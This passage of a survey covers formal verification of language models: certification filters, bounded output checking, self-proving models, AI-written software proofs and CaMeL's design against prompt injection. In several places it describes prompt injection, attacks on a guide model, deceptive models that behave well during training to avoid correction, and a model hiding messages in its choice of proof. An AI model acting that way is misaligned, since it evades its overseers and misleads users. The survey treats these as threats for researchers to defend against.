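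*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing the part of a GPT-2-sized model that handles quotation marks with a small symbolic program. It then proves several properties of the resulting three-connection circuit on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. These proofs do not apply to unmodified GPT-2.

### From a sentence to a region

Ideally, a guarantee would cover every sentence that means the same as a given one. A verifier needs those sentences represented as a region of numbers, and researchers have tried several ways to define it. The simplest is a ball around each word's embedding, but Liu, Zhang and Zhao concede that such a ball may contain few meaningful words.

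Ladner and Althoff start with all the versions of a sentence that can be made by swapping in synonyms. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions. For each position, they take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the synonyms, so one set covers every version. The set also includes all the blends between synonyms, which don't correspond to any word.

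The safeNLP benchmark, from the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses boxes instead. Its classifier has to recognise when a user asks if the chatbot is a robot. For each of the 30 numbers that represent a sentence, the box runs from the lowest to the highest value among that sentence's reworded versions.

Suppose each sentence were represented by only two numbers, and two ways of asking "Are you a robot?" landed at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest box around them, which is meant to cover all paraphrases of the question, is the whole square. It includes the corner (1, 0), at a distance of 1 from each sentence. "Do you own a robot?" might land there, and the specification would then require the wrong answer. With 30 numbers the box has about a billion corners, most of them far from any sentence used to draw it. A paraphrase that nobody thought of can also land outside the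 box, where the proof doesn't apply.

When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21 per cent of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, since a different word can call for a different continuation. But the claim that the next token stays the same is false in all of these cases, so no verifier can prove it, however precise.

### Why "every prompt" is out of reach for a search

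A user can type anything, so a guarantee for one sentence and its neighbours is little help against an attacker. The obvious next step is to prove a claim about all prompts up to a given length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier which only runs the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt, since any prompt it skips could break the rule. A verifier that examines the model's internals could instead allow any token at each position, but its region would then include every blend of tokens, and bounds that are already loose for one word would be useless. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification needs a set of prompts with a compact description, such as a pattern. The alternative is an argument that does not depend on the prompt.

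### A guide model that never sees the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found an argument of that kind. Their system, VALID, combines two language models. The large one, L, reads the user's prompt x and proposes an answer y. The small one, G, is a guide trained from scratch on text from the intended domain, and it never reads the prompt. VALID compares the probabilities that the two models give to the proposed answer and releases it only if

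L(y | x) ≤ cᴺ · G(y),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and c is a factor that the developer chooses. If the answer fails the test, L proposes another, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer.

The proof takes a few lines. In one round, the chance that L proposes a particular answer y is L(y | x). If y passes the test, that chance is at most cᴺ · G(y), because that is what the test checks. If y fails, the system never releases it and the chance is zero. Either way, one round releases y with probability at most cᴺ · G(y), and T rounds can raise the total at most T-fold:

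chance of releasing y ≤ T · cᴺ · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the limit holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The proof also doesn't depend on the size of L or how it works.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, c = 4 and T = 1, and L gives each token a probability of 0.1. If the answer is in the domain, the guide might give each token 0.05. L's probability is then twice the guide's at each token, within the allowed factor of four, so the system releases the answer. If the answer is about tax fraud, the guide might give each token 0.01. L's probability is then ten times the guide's, so the system rejects the answer. The certificate for this answer is (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

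The system always rejects the tax-fraud answer if an attacker finds a prompt that makes L certain to write it, because a probability of 1 is far above the limit of 10⁻¹⁴. The attacker would do better with a prompt that keeps the answer's probability just below the limit, but then L almost never proposes it.

The same test can reject good answers. If L gives each token of a correct medical answer a probability of 0.9, while the guide gives each 0.05, the ratio is 18 and the system refuses. A more capable L may therefore lead to more refusals unless the guide improves too. Emde and colleagues trained their medical guide partly on L's answers, which should narrow the gap.

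The bound also depends on the answer's length. With the same per-token probabilities, a three-token tax-fraud answer has a weaker certificate of 0.04³, or about six in 100,000. If c times the guide's average probability per token is more than 1, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

### Bounds and wrongly refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains:

| Domain | Large model | Guide | Off-topic test text |
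|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 34 million weights | Film reviews, other short texts, an old Bible |
| Computer-science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 109 million weights | The same, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 184 million weights | Questions on other subjects, such as geography |

With c set so that the system wrongly refused a tenth of the in-domain test answers, 95 per cent of the off-topic answers in all three domains had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. For half of the off-topic answers in the medical test, the certificate was at least 10²⁴ times lower than L's probability of giving the answer under an ordinary prompt. This comparison favours L, because an attack could make L more likely to give these answers.

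A developer would more likely choose an acceptable risk first and then check how many answers the system refuses. To bring the bound for every off-topic answer in the medical test set below 10⁻⁵, the system had to refuse 15 per cent of the in-domain answers. The bound is weaker and the refusals are more frequent than the 95 per cent figure suggests, because the filter must now be strict enough for the worst off-topic answer.

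On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, Llama 3 alone scored 73.4 per cent. The score fell to 66.7 per cent with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 per cent with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues checked separately whether L chose the right option and whether the filter would release the reference answer, and counted a question as correct only if both were true. The score for a chatbot in use could be higher or lower, because the filter would check L's own wording instead of the reference answer.

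Even so, a loss of about seven points is small for a bound that holds against every prompt. The certified image classifiers lost more than that to withstand changes of 2/255. VALID loses less because it leaves L's weights unchanged and guarantees a much weaker property.

### What the guide stands in for

The certificate for an answer y depends on G(y), the probability that the guide gives it. The proof does not refer to subjects such as health or tax fraud, so the certificate is useful only if G gives low probabilities to everything outside the domain, as the developer hopes.

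The guide doesn't receive the question as input, so it can't be used to check whether an answer fits. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot whose guide has learned that "Once a year" is a likely answer. The system may then give the same answer when a user asks how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide's input includes that subject.

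A small guide is also unreliable at distinguishing meanings. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "This drug is not safe in pregnancy" are both medical sentences, and the guide may assign them about the same probability. Emde and colleagues expect that VALID can't separate similar sentences with opposite meanings, and say that it silences a model rather than aligning it. A health chatbot's most dangerous answers are probably wrong medical advice, which is inside the domain.

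An attacker can also attack the guide through L. A prompt might tell L to begin its answer with a strange string of characters, chosen to make the guide give high probabilities to whatever comes next. The theorem still holds, but its right-hand side is now large. Emde and colleagues consider this attack hard, because the attacker sees only whether the system answered, and a guide trained on no text about bombs is unlikely to give a high probability to instructions for making one.

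A more basic limitation is that each certificate covers one exact answer. A forbidden answer that can be worded in 100,000 ways, each with a limit of 10⁻⁵, could in principle appear every time. To cover all wordings, we can add up the certificates. For forbidden answers of N tokens, this gives

total chance ≤ T · cᴺ · (the guide's total probability for all of them).

With c = 4 and ten tokens, the factor in front is about a million. For the total to stay below one in a thousand, the guide would have to give all forbidden ten-token answers a combined probability below one in a billion. With 100 tokens, the factor is about 10⁶⁰. Computing the guide's total also requires an exact definition of "forbidden", which the guide was supposed to replace.

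Emde and colleagues therefore certify a finite list of off-topic answers and treat it as a sample of the rest. For a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ if the developer can tolerate one answer from the list per year. That limit is low enough if the list has one entry, but with 1,000 entries, each at the limit, the bound allows up to 315 such answers a year. The real number would probably be far lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that.

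### Rules that a program can enforce token by token

Grammar-constrained decoding ensures that answers obey a formal grammar, whatever the prompt or the weights. The developer writes the grammar, which might be the rules of a programming language or a form with fixed fields. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. The main exception is an answer that reaches the length limit before it is complete.

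If the grammar allows only two digits in the dose field, the model can't write 400, but it can still write 90 when the right dose is 9. Developers can enforce only rules that a program can check on an unfinished text, so they can't enforce sound medical advice.

Enforcing the form of an output can even make its content worse. Suppose a model must report on a bridge with the single word "safe" or "unsafe". It is about to write "not safe", so it gives "not" a probability of 0.90, "safe" 0.06 and "unsafe" 0.04. The program that enforces the form removes "not" and rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40. The output is now valid but will usually be "safe", although the model had given a probability of 94 per cent to answers that meant the bridge was unsafe.

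Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the grammar or without VALID's guide. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to verify the model itself.

### Every answer to one prompt

BEAVER takes a fixed prompt and bounds the probability that the answer breaks a rule. The rule can be any deterministic program that checks a finished answer. VALID instead takes a fixed answer and covers all prompts.

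BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. At the start, the chance of an acceptable answer could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the model begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, "Sure" with 0.3 and something else with 0.1. BEAVER follows the most probable branch first. It might find that nine times out of ten the answer ends after "Sorry", which is a complete refusal, so the chance of an acceptable answer is at least 0.54. If it then finds harmful complete answers under "Sure" with a total probability of 0.24, the chance of an acceptable answer must lie between 0.54 and 0.76. These limits are sound whenever the program stops, because everything it hasn't explored counts as undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always following the most probable branch needs the fewest runs of the model to settle everything above a given probability.

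They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights. Each prompt combined an ordinary test request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave, and answers could have up to 32 tokens. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that more than 10 per cent of the answers break the rule, and as safe if it proves that at most 10 per cent do:

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
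|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. On toxic text, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method that draws random answers and adds up their probabilities. BEAVER is sound even on a model with 70 billion weights because, like VALID, it uses only the model's output probabilities.

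The program is much better at proving that a model breaks a rule than at proving that it follows one. Even for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3, the average gap between the upper and lower limits on the probability of toxic text was still 22 percentage points when the program stopped. To prove that a model breaks a rule less than once in a million answers, the program would have to account for all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of branches grows rapidly with the length of the answer. The standard for a "safe" verdict is also loose, because a prompt can receive one even if one answer in ten is toxic. The program uses a learned classifier to identify toxic text, so its proofs about toxicity can be no more reliable than that classifier.

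Wadhwa and colleagues extend the result to many prompts by sampling. For every model, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the hostile prompts in their privacy test have more than a 10 per cent chance of making the model reveal an email address from a leaked collection. This bound applies only to prompts drawn from their own list, and an attacker could use others.

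They also applied BEAVER to two models that write out their reasoning before answering, and examined cases where the reasoning contained a draft of the code that passed the security check. BEAVER still proved that the final answer was risky in 22 per cent of these cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other, a risk that someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

Model checking, an older technique for verifying software and hardware, can express more complicated rules about how an answer develops. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turn the possible continuations of a prompt into a network of states, one for each partial text, with the model's probabilities on the links between them. A standard model checker then computes, for example, the chance that the text ever mentions more men than women, or that it is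 positive in tone at every step.

To keep the network small, their tool follows only the most likely tokens, for instance up to three at each step, or enough to make up 90 per cent of the probability. With up to three tokens per step, ten steps give at most 59,049 complete texts. But if each step keeps 90 per cent of the probability, only 35 per cent is left after ten steps. The tool sends the rest to an end state without examining it. If it computes a probability of zero for biased text, it therefore found none in the part it examined. BEAVER also leaves out unlikely tokens, but adds their probability to the upper limit, so its result holds for the whole model.

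### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to avoid the explosion by translating the transformer into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and one matrix (a table of numbers) for each token. It computes the probability of a text by multiplying the matrices of the text's tokens in order.

This makes it possible to compute a total over all texts without listing them. The total over all texts of ten tokens is the sum of all the matrices, raised to the tenth power. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that takes one long addition and a few multiplications instead of 10⁴⁷ runs. Combining an automaton with a second one that describes a pattern gives exact answers about every text that fits the pattern.

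The translation begins with attention, which computes a weighted average and so needs only two running totals, one of the weights and one of the weighted values. If two words have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2, the totals are 4 and 16, and the average is 16/4 = 4. A third word with weight 4 and value 9 raises the totals to 8 and 52 and the average to 6.5. A recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory, can do the same calculation. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) had already proved an equivalence of this kind.

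The second step approximates the recurrent network with an automaton, which brings back the combinatorial explosion. The procedure fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every ending, up to a chosen length, and runs the network once for each entry. With 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The construction is also limited to transformers with a single layer, and even GPT-2 small has 12.

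Agarwal and colleagues add a statistical test that compares an automaton with a model. The test needs only samples of the model's text, so it could in principle apply to a model whose weights are secret. It accepts an automaton if the total difference between the two sets of probabilities is below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a kind of text that the automaton never produces could still make up one in 200 of the model's answers. That may be close enough to study how a model usually writes, but this bound is millions of times weaker than the limits VALID proves for single answers.

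## Models that prove each answer

A proof about a whole language model has to cover answers that nobody will ever request. A user who asks one question only needs to know whether that answer is right, and sometimes a short calculation can check this without any knowledge of the model. The proof then covers only the output, so the model can be as large and opaque as necessary.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give an answer and then prove to a fixed program that it is correct. They call the models self-proving and the program a verifier. Unlike the verifiers in earlier sections, this one checks answers and never examines the model's weights.

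### A verifier that no model can fool

The model proves its answer to a verifier through an interactive proof, a concept that Goldwasser helped create in the 1980s. The model first states an answer y to a question x. The verifier may then send queries, and it accepts or rejects the answer after the model's last reply. People write each verifier by hand for one kind of problem. It must use less computation than solving the problem would, because otherwise it could work out the answer itself.

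Such a verifier has to be complete and sound, although both words now apply to answers instead of networks. Completeness means that an honest prover can always get the correct answer accepted. Soundness means that

for every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover, the chance of acceptance ≤ s.

The number s is the soundness error. The limit holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code, so it applies to deceptive models as well as incompetent ones.

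Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices, A and B, and returns C. The verifier picks a random column vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than computing AB. A wrong C passes one check with probability at most one half, and passes twenty independent checks with probability below one in a million.

Soundness depends only on the verifier, but training has to produce verifiability, the chance that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from a given distribution. This is an average over questions, so the model may fail to prove its answer to any particular one. The chance that the model gives a wrong answer and the verifier still accepts it is at most s, so a model with verifiability β answers correctly at least β − s of the time.

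A user can ask again if an answer fails the check, but each attempt adds to the chance that a wrong answer is accepted. Over 100 attempts, that chance is at most 100 × s, so s has to be small.

### Two ways to train the prover

Transcript learning trains the model to reproduce, token by token, example exchanges that the verifier accepted. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF) has the model produce its own answers and proofs, and adjusts the weights only when the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that RLVF's updates point, on average, in the direction that raises verifiability fastest. Transcript learning's updates do the same for the chance that the model reproduces an example exactly, which is a lower bound on verifiability. They also prove that transcript learning converges, but only under a concavity assumption that deep networks don't generally meet.

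Transcript learning needs a supply of accepted proofs, which usually requires an existing program that solves the problem. Sometimes a developer can work backwards instead. For example, to produce prime numbers p with the factors of p − 1, the developer can choose the factors first and then test whether their product plus one is prime. A model trained on such examples may learn quirks of how they were generated instead of learning the problem. RLVF needs no examples, but a model that never produces an accepted proof never gets an update, so training has to start from a model that sometimes succeeds.

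The experiment concerns the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that

1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 53 and can't be larger. A false claim always fails. The number 51 doesn't divide 212, and although 1 divides both numbers, every whole-number combination of them is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is therefore zero.

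Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered correctness by only about one percentage point. But after plain transcript learning, nearly two in five answers were correct but had no valid proof. A user who keeps only answers with accepted proofs never gets a wrong answer from any of these models, but also discards the correct answers that lack a valid proof.

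The models did best when the training examples included the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the divisor. They proved some answers that needed more steps than the examples included, so they did more than replay the algorithm. But this method requires a fast program for the task to exist already. RLVF doesn't, but its single run took more than a month, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with intermediate steps. Either way, each kind of problem needs a separate model. The experiment shows that a network can learn to prove its answers, but not yet that this works for problems where a network would be useful.

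### Checking in training and checking in use

A revised version of the work appeared at NeurIPS as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training language models, as an implementation of RLVF. The two are similar, but the guarantee is usually lost. In typical mathematics training, a program compares the model's answer with a known one. When a user later asks a new question, there is no known answer, so nothing checks the reply. The model may well be more accurate on average, but the user has no guarantee that a particular answer is correct.

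*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction. Games between a prover and a verifier had mainly been used to train models, whereas self-proving models have a verifier check each answer the user receives, and only this check provides the guarantee.

### Proofs of software, written by AI

Software suits this arrangement because proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq already supply the verifier. The prover writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. An AI may find the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap in it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applies this approach to cryptographic code in commercial use. Translation tools turn the code into Lean, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, work on the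 proofs. The kernel removes the need to trust the provers, but the translation must still be trusted because the proofs are about the Lean version of the code.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far larger project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proves security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can find a crash but can't rule one out, because it can't try every input. For a library that accepts inputs of up to 64 megabytes, the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

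EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each start from one of 239 entry points, the small programs through which the tests call a library. Each proof shows that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. In the process, Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years, as one would hope, because an attempt to prove a false property has to fail at some step.

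The proofs described by Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* come to about 750,000 lines per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines. Either way, nobody will ever read the proofs, and nobody needs to if the kernel that checks them is sound.

AI also appears to save a lot of labour on other proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, needed four person-weeks in July 2025 to prove by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. It now expects AI agents to do more than 95 per cent of such a proof and cut the time to under a week, but this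 is a guess.

The 123 libraries are verified only for the chosen entry points, and only within a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different code, so the proofs don't automatically apply to them. Keles explains that an advantage of working on compiled code is that nobody has to trust the compiler or write a mathematical model of each programming language. But the models of the processor and the operating system could still be wrong.

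The property is also a modest one. An image decoder that ignores its input and exits at once would satisfy it perfectly.

### Whether AI makes networks easier to prove

AI has already made it easier to write a verifier for neural networks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points and the winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344.0, a gap smaller than the 100 points available on a single benchmark. An older verifier from the same university as Vibecheck, nnenum, came eleventh, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered only 12 benchmarks.

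Vibecheck mostly combines published techniques, including straight-line bounds with adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the only part that may be new is a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. So the AI's main contribution was the engineering, which it did in two months. The need for that engineering had previously limited strong verifiers to a few large teams.

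Vibecheck's verdicts lack the protection that Lean offers, however. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, no small kernel checks the argument, so the user has to trust a large body of AI-written code. The competition's scoring gives only partial reassurance, because a false "holds" is penalised only if some tool produces a valid counterexample and otherwise earns full points. A verifier could instead write out its case splits and bounds for a small program to check. Whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier would then hardly matter, though the record for a hard problem could run to billions of cases.

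The libraries differ more fundamentally from the networks in that programmers wrote them. A programmer who wrote a loop usually had a reason to think that it would stay within its memory, and a proof can follow that reason. If the reason is wrong, someone can repair the line. Nobody wrote a trained network knowing why it would stay within its bounds, and repairing it changes weights that affect everything else it does.

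Complexity theory also limits what a better prover can do. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Unless NP = co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt, some true properties of these networks therefore have no proof whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This limit concerns the worst cases, and trained networks may be easier to verify, but it means that a more intelligent prover alone can't make verification efficient for every network.

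AI labour could help most with the proofs that follow a network's mechanism. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who worked on the library proofs, also worked on the compact proofs for transformers that find the largest number in a list. A language model could presumably write thousands of strategies for such proofs. It would still face the small, unstructured errors that made the shorter proofs fail, unless it also helped to design networks with fewer of them.

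### False properties and wrong specifications

If a network lacks a property, faster search only helps people discover this sooner. A prover a thousand times faster would find the ACAS Xu networks' failures earlier, but someone would still have to change the networks to fix them.

Wrong specifications are harder to deal with, because the proof still succeeds and nothing looks wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked an AI model to formalise a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, and that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models.

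Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* supports this. People spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, which they reviewed over dozens of iterations. A theorem may take only a few lines to state, but a whole cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, so the division of labour is worthwhile, even though it leaves the least mechanical part to people.

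Keles adds that reputation used to provide some protection. When experts spent years verifying a compiler, others could assume that the property was worth proving, though the verified systems still had bugs. That assumption fails when anyone can request a proof. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of speaking of "formally verified software". This seems right, especially for neural networks, where even experts struggle to write down the property they want.

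A correct specification can also leave a model more freedom than whoever wrote it intended. For the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the pair 4 and −5 proves the answer 53 just as well as 1 and −1 does, and there are infinitely many other valid pairs. A model could pass a hidden message through its choice of pair, because the verifier accepts any valid one. Two programs that meet the same specification can also differ, for instance in how long they take to run.

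### Agents with fixed data flows

The software around a model can enforce some guarantees about the model's actions without searching for a proof. An agent that reads email is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a message and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this with a system called CaMeL.

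Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to the address in Maria's last email. One language model, the planner, sees only this request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, fetch the contract, and send it. Another model, the reader, gets the text of the email and returns an address. The reader can't use tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add a step such as forwarding the whole inbox.

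The hidden instruction could still make the reader return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against written policies. In this case, the label would show that the address came from an untrusted email, and a suitable policy would block the contract or require the user's approval.

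The order of steps is fixed by construction, so an attacker's text cannot change it, even if it misleads the model that reads it. The guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies, which people can inspect, and not on either model's weights. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The seven-point loss is similar to that of VALID, the filter that compares a chatbot with a small guide model, on medical questions at its looser limit.

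The approach loses more performance when the next step depends on what the agent sees. An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) instead has the planner write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. On a benchmark of computer tasks, this kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of the strongest unprotected models. An attacker who can alter what appears on the screen can still steer the agent into a branch that the plan allows but that the user wouldn't have wanted.

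CaMeL doesn't ensure that a reply is true, either. If the user asks for a summary of an email, text in the email can still cause the model that reads it to write a misleading summary. No policy applies, because no forbidden data has moved. If the policies require approval too often, users will start to approve requests without reading them.

### Questions without a checkable answer

The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including many that are far too hard to solve in practice. But the verifier needs an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for whether a patient should have an operation, whether an essay is fair or whether a company should hire someone. Most people ask language models questions more like these than like finding a greatest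 common divisor.

One response is to train the verifier as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains two networks together, one to argue for an answer and the other to decide whether to accept it. The hope is that the protocol will make the verifier more reliable than it would be alone, even if the protocol is not mathematically sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) places self-proving models in a separate line of work, in which people write the verifiers by hand. The difference matters for safety because a learned verifier can have adversarial examples, and training a model to convince it is in effect a search for them.

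A person can act as the verifier, but people skip steps and get tired. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that most work on verifying model outputs assumes that the verifier checks them correctly. Without that assumption, researchers have to measure the soundness error in experiments, and measurements on past arguments don't bound the error that a more persuasive model could cause.

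Many answers contain both parts that a program can prove and parts that it can't. In a tax return, for example, it can prove that the sums are right and that the form follows from the figures entered, but not that a trip to Lisbon was for business. Proving that an action is safe is harder still, because the proof needs a specification of the action's effects in the world, which the proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI try to provide. Having a checker handle the exact part of a task reduces what people have to judge, but the decisions left to them are often the most important.

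## Training against a learned test of acceptable behaviour

Nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer, but people can often recognise one, and a network can learn to imitate their judgements. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested using such a network as the specification. Developers would then train a model until a verifier could show that the model never fails this learned test.

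### Why good average behaviour is not enough

Christiano's concern was that a powerful system could do irreversible damage the first time it failed badly. Ordinary testing gives little protection against this. Evan Hubinger, who developed Christiano's ideas in 2019 and 2020, considered a model that has behaved acceptably for m steps. Assume that every step carries the same chance of failure and that, before testing, every value of that chance was equally likely. The probability of at least one failure in the next n steps is then

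n / (m + n + 1).

After a million acceptable steps, the chance of a failure within the next million is about one half.

A year after Christiano, DeepMind published a related programme in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), which called any behaviour that breaks a specification a bug. The team set out to find bugs faster, to train models that meet their specifications, and to prove that the models meet them. Some of their agents navigated mazes as well as people on average, but failed completely in a few surprisingly simple ones. Random testing almost never found those mazes, so the team searched for them deliberately. They also wanted systems to learn specifications from human feedback, because correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

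A deliberate search can still miss failures. Christiano imagined a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would find 24 failures, and a thousand years only ten more.

A proof would cover them all. Let f be the model and a the learned test, which reads an input and the model's output and gives unacceptable behaviour a negative score. The specification is

∀x ∈ X: a(x, f(x)) ≥ 0.

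Feeding the output of the model f into the learned test a makes one larger network, so proving that the score never falls below zero is a standard verification problem. Certified training could minimise a provable bound on how far the score can fall below zero. The test runs only during training and verification, so it can be much slower than the model. Christiano suggested using a slow, careful model of a human overseer as the test, with other AI systems helping the overseer remain more capable than the model being tested.

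The verifier has to bound both the model and the learned test, and bounding one network is already difficult. Christiano answered that acceptable behaviour is an undemanding requirement. A model can make a mistake and still behave acceptably, and the test has to catch only a model that competently pursues a goal nobody intended. A model might meet such a requirement with a wide margin, which would make the proof easier. But robustness to small changes in an image also sounds undemanding, and certified training for it can greatly reduce accuracy.

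ARC's plan to train against an estimated probability of catastrophe is a version of this idea without the proof, and it also needs an estimator that the model can't fool.

### A property that is easier to check than safety

Hubinger was most concerned about deceptive models, which behave well during training only to stop training from changing their goals. A model like that would try to pass any test for deception. Hubinger therefore proposed checking for some other property, A, that rules deception out and is easier to recognise. Two conditions have to hold:

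every model that has A is safe;
if a model is safe and the overseer judges that it has A, then it does have A.

The second condition guarantees nothing about unsafe models, since they might fool the overseer, so training must never reach one. Training must start from a safe model, and every path from there to an unsafe model must pass through models that have lost A but are still safe. The overseer can recognise that these models lack A, and training can then turn back. A wider band of such models gives more warning, but it also excludes more models that are safe and useful.

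Hubinger's leading candidate for A was myopia, which roughly means optimising only for the current step. A myopic model has no incentive to behave well now for a later gain. Hubinger never finished this agenda, which dates from about 2020, and has since changed some views on alignment.

The agenda also uses "verification" loosely. The overseer would inspect the model with interpretability tools and form a judgement, without producing a certificate. A formal proof of myopia would be harder than a proof of robustness, because myopia concerns why a model gives an output as well as what the output is. Proofs that follow a network's mechanism have so far succeeded mainly on tiny networks.

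Some failures are too hard for any practical search to find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce such an input. Christiano and Hubinger proposed letting the adversary describe the input instead of producing it, and having the overseer judge what the model would do with it.

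Verifiers based on bounds already do something similar. Interval arithmetic includes outputs that no input produces, so it would probably include the case where the hidden check succeeds, even though nobody can produce an input that makes it succeed. The verifier would then return "unknown" and would not certify the model.

### Specifications that contain a network

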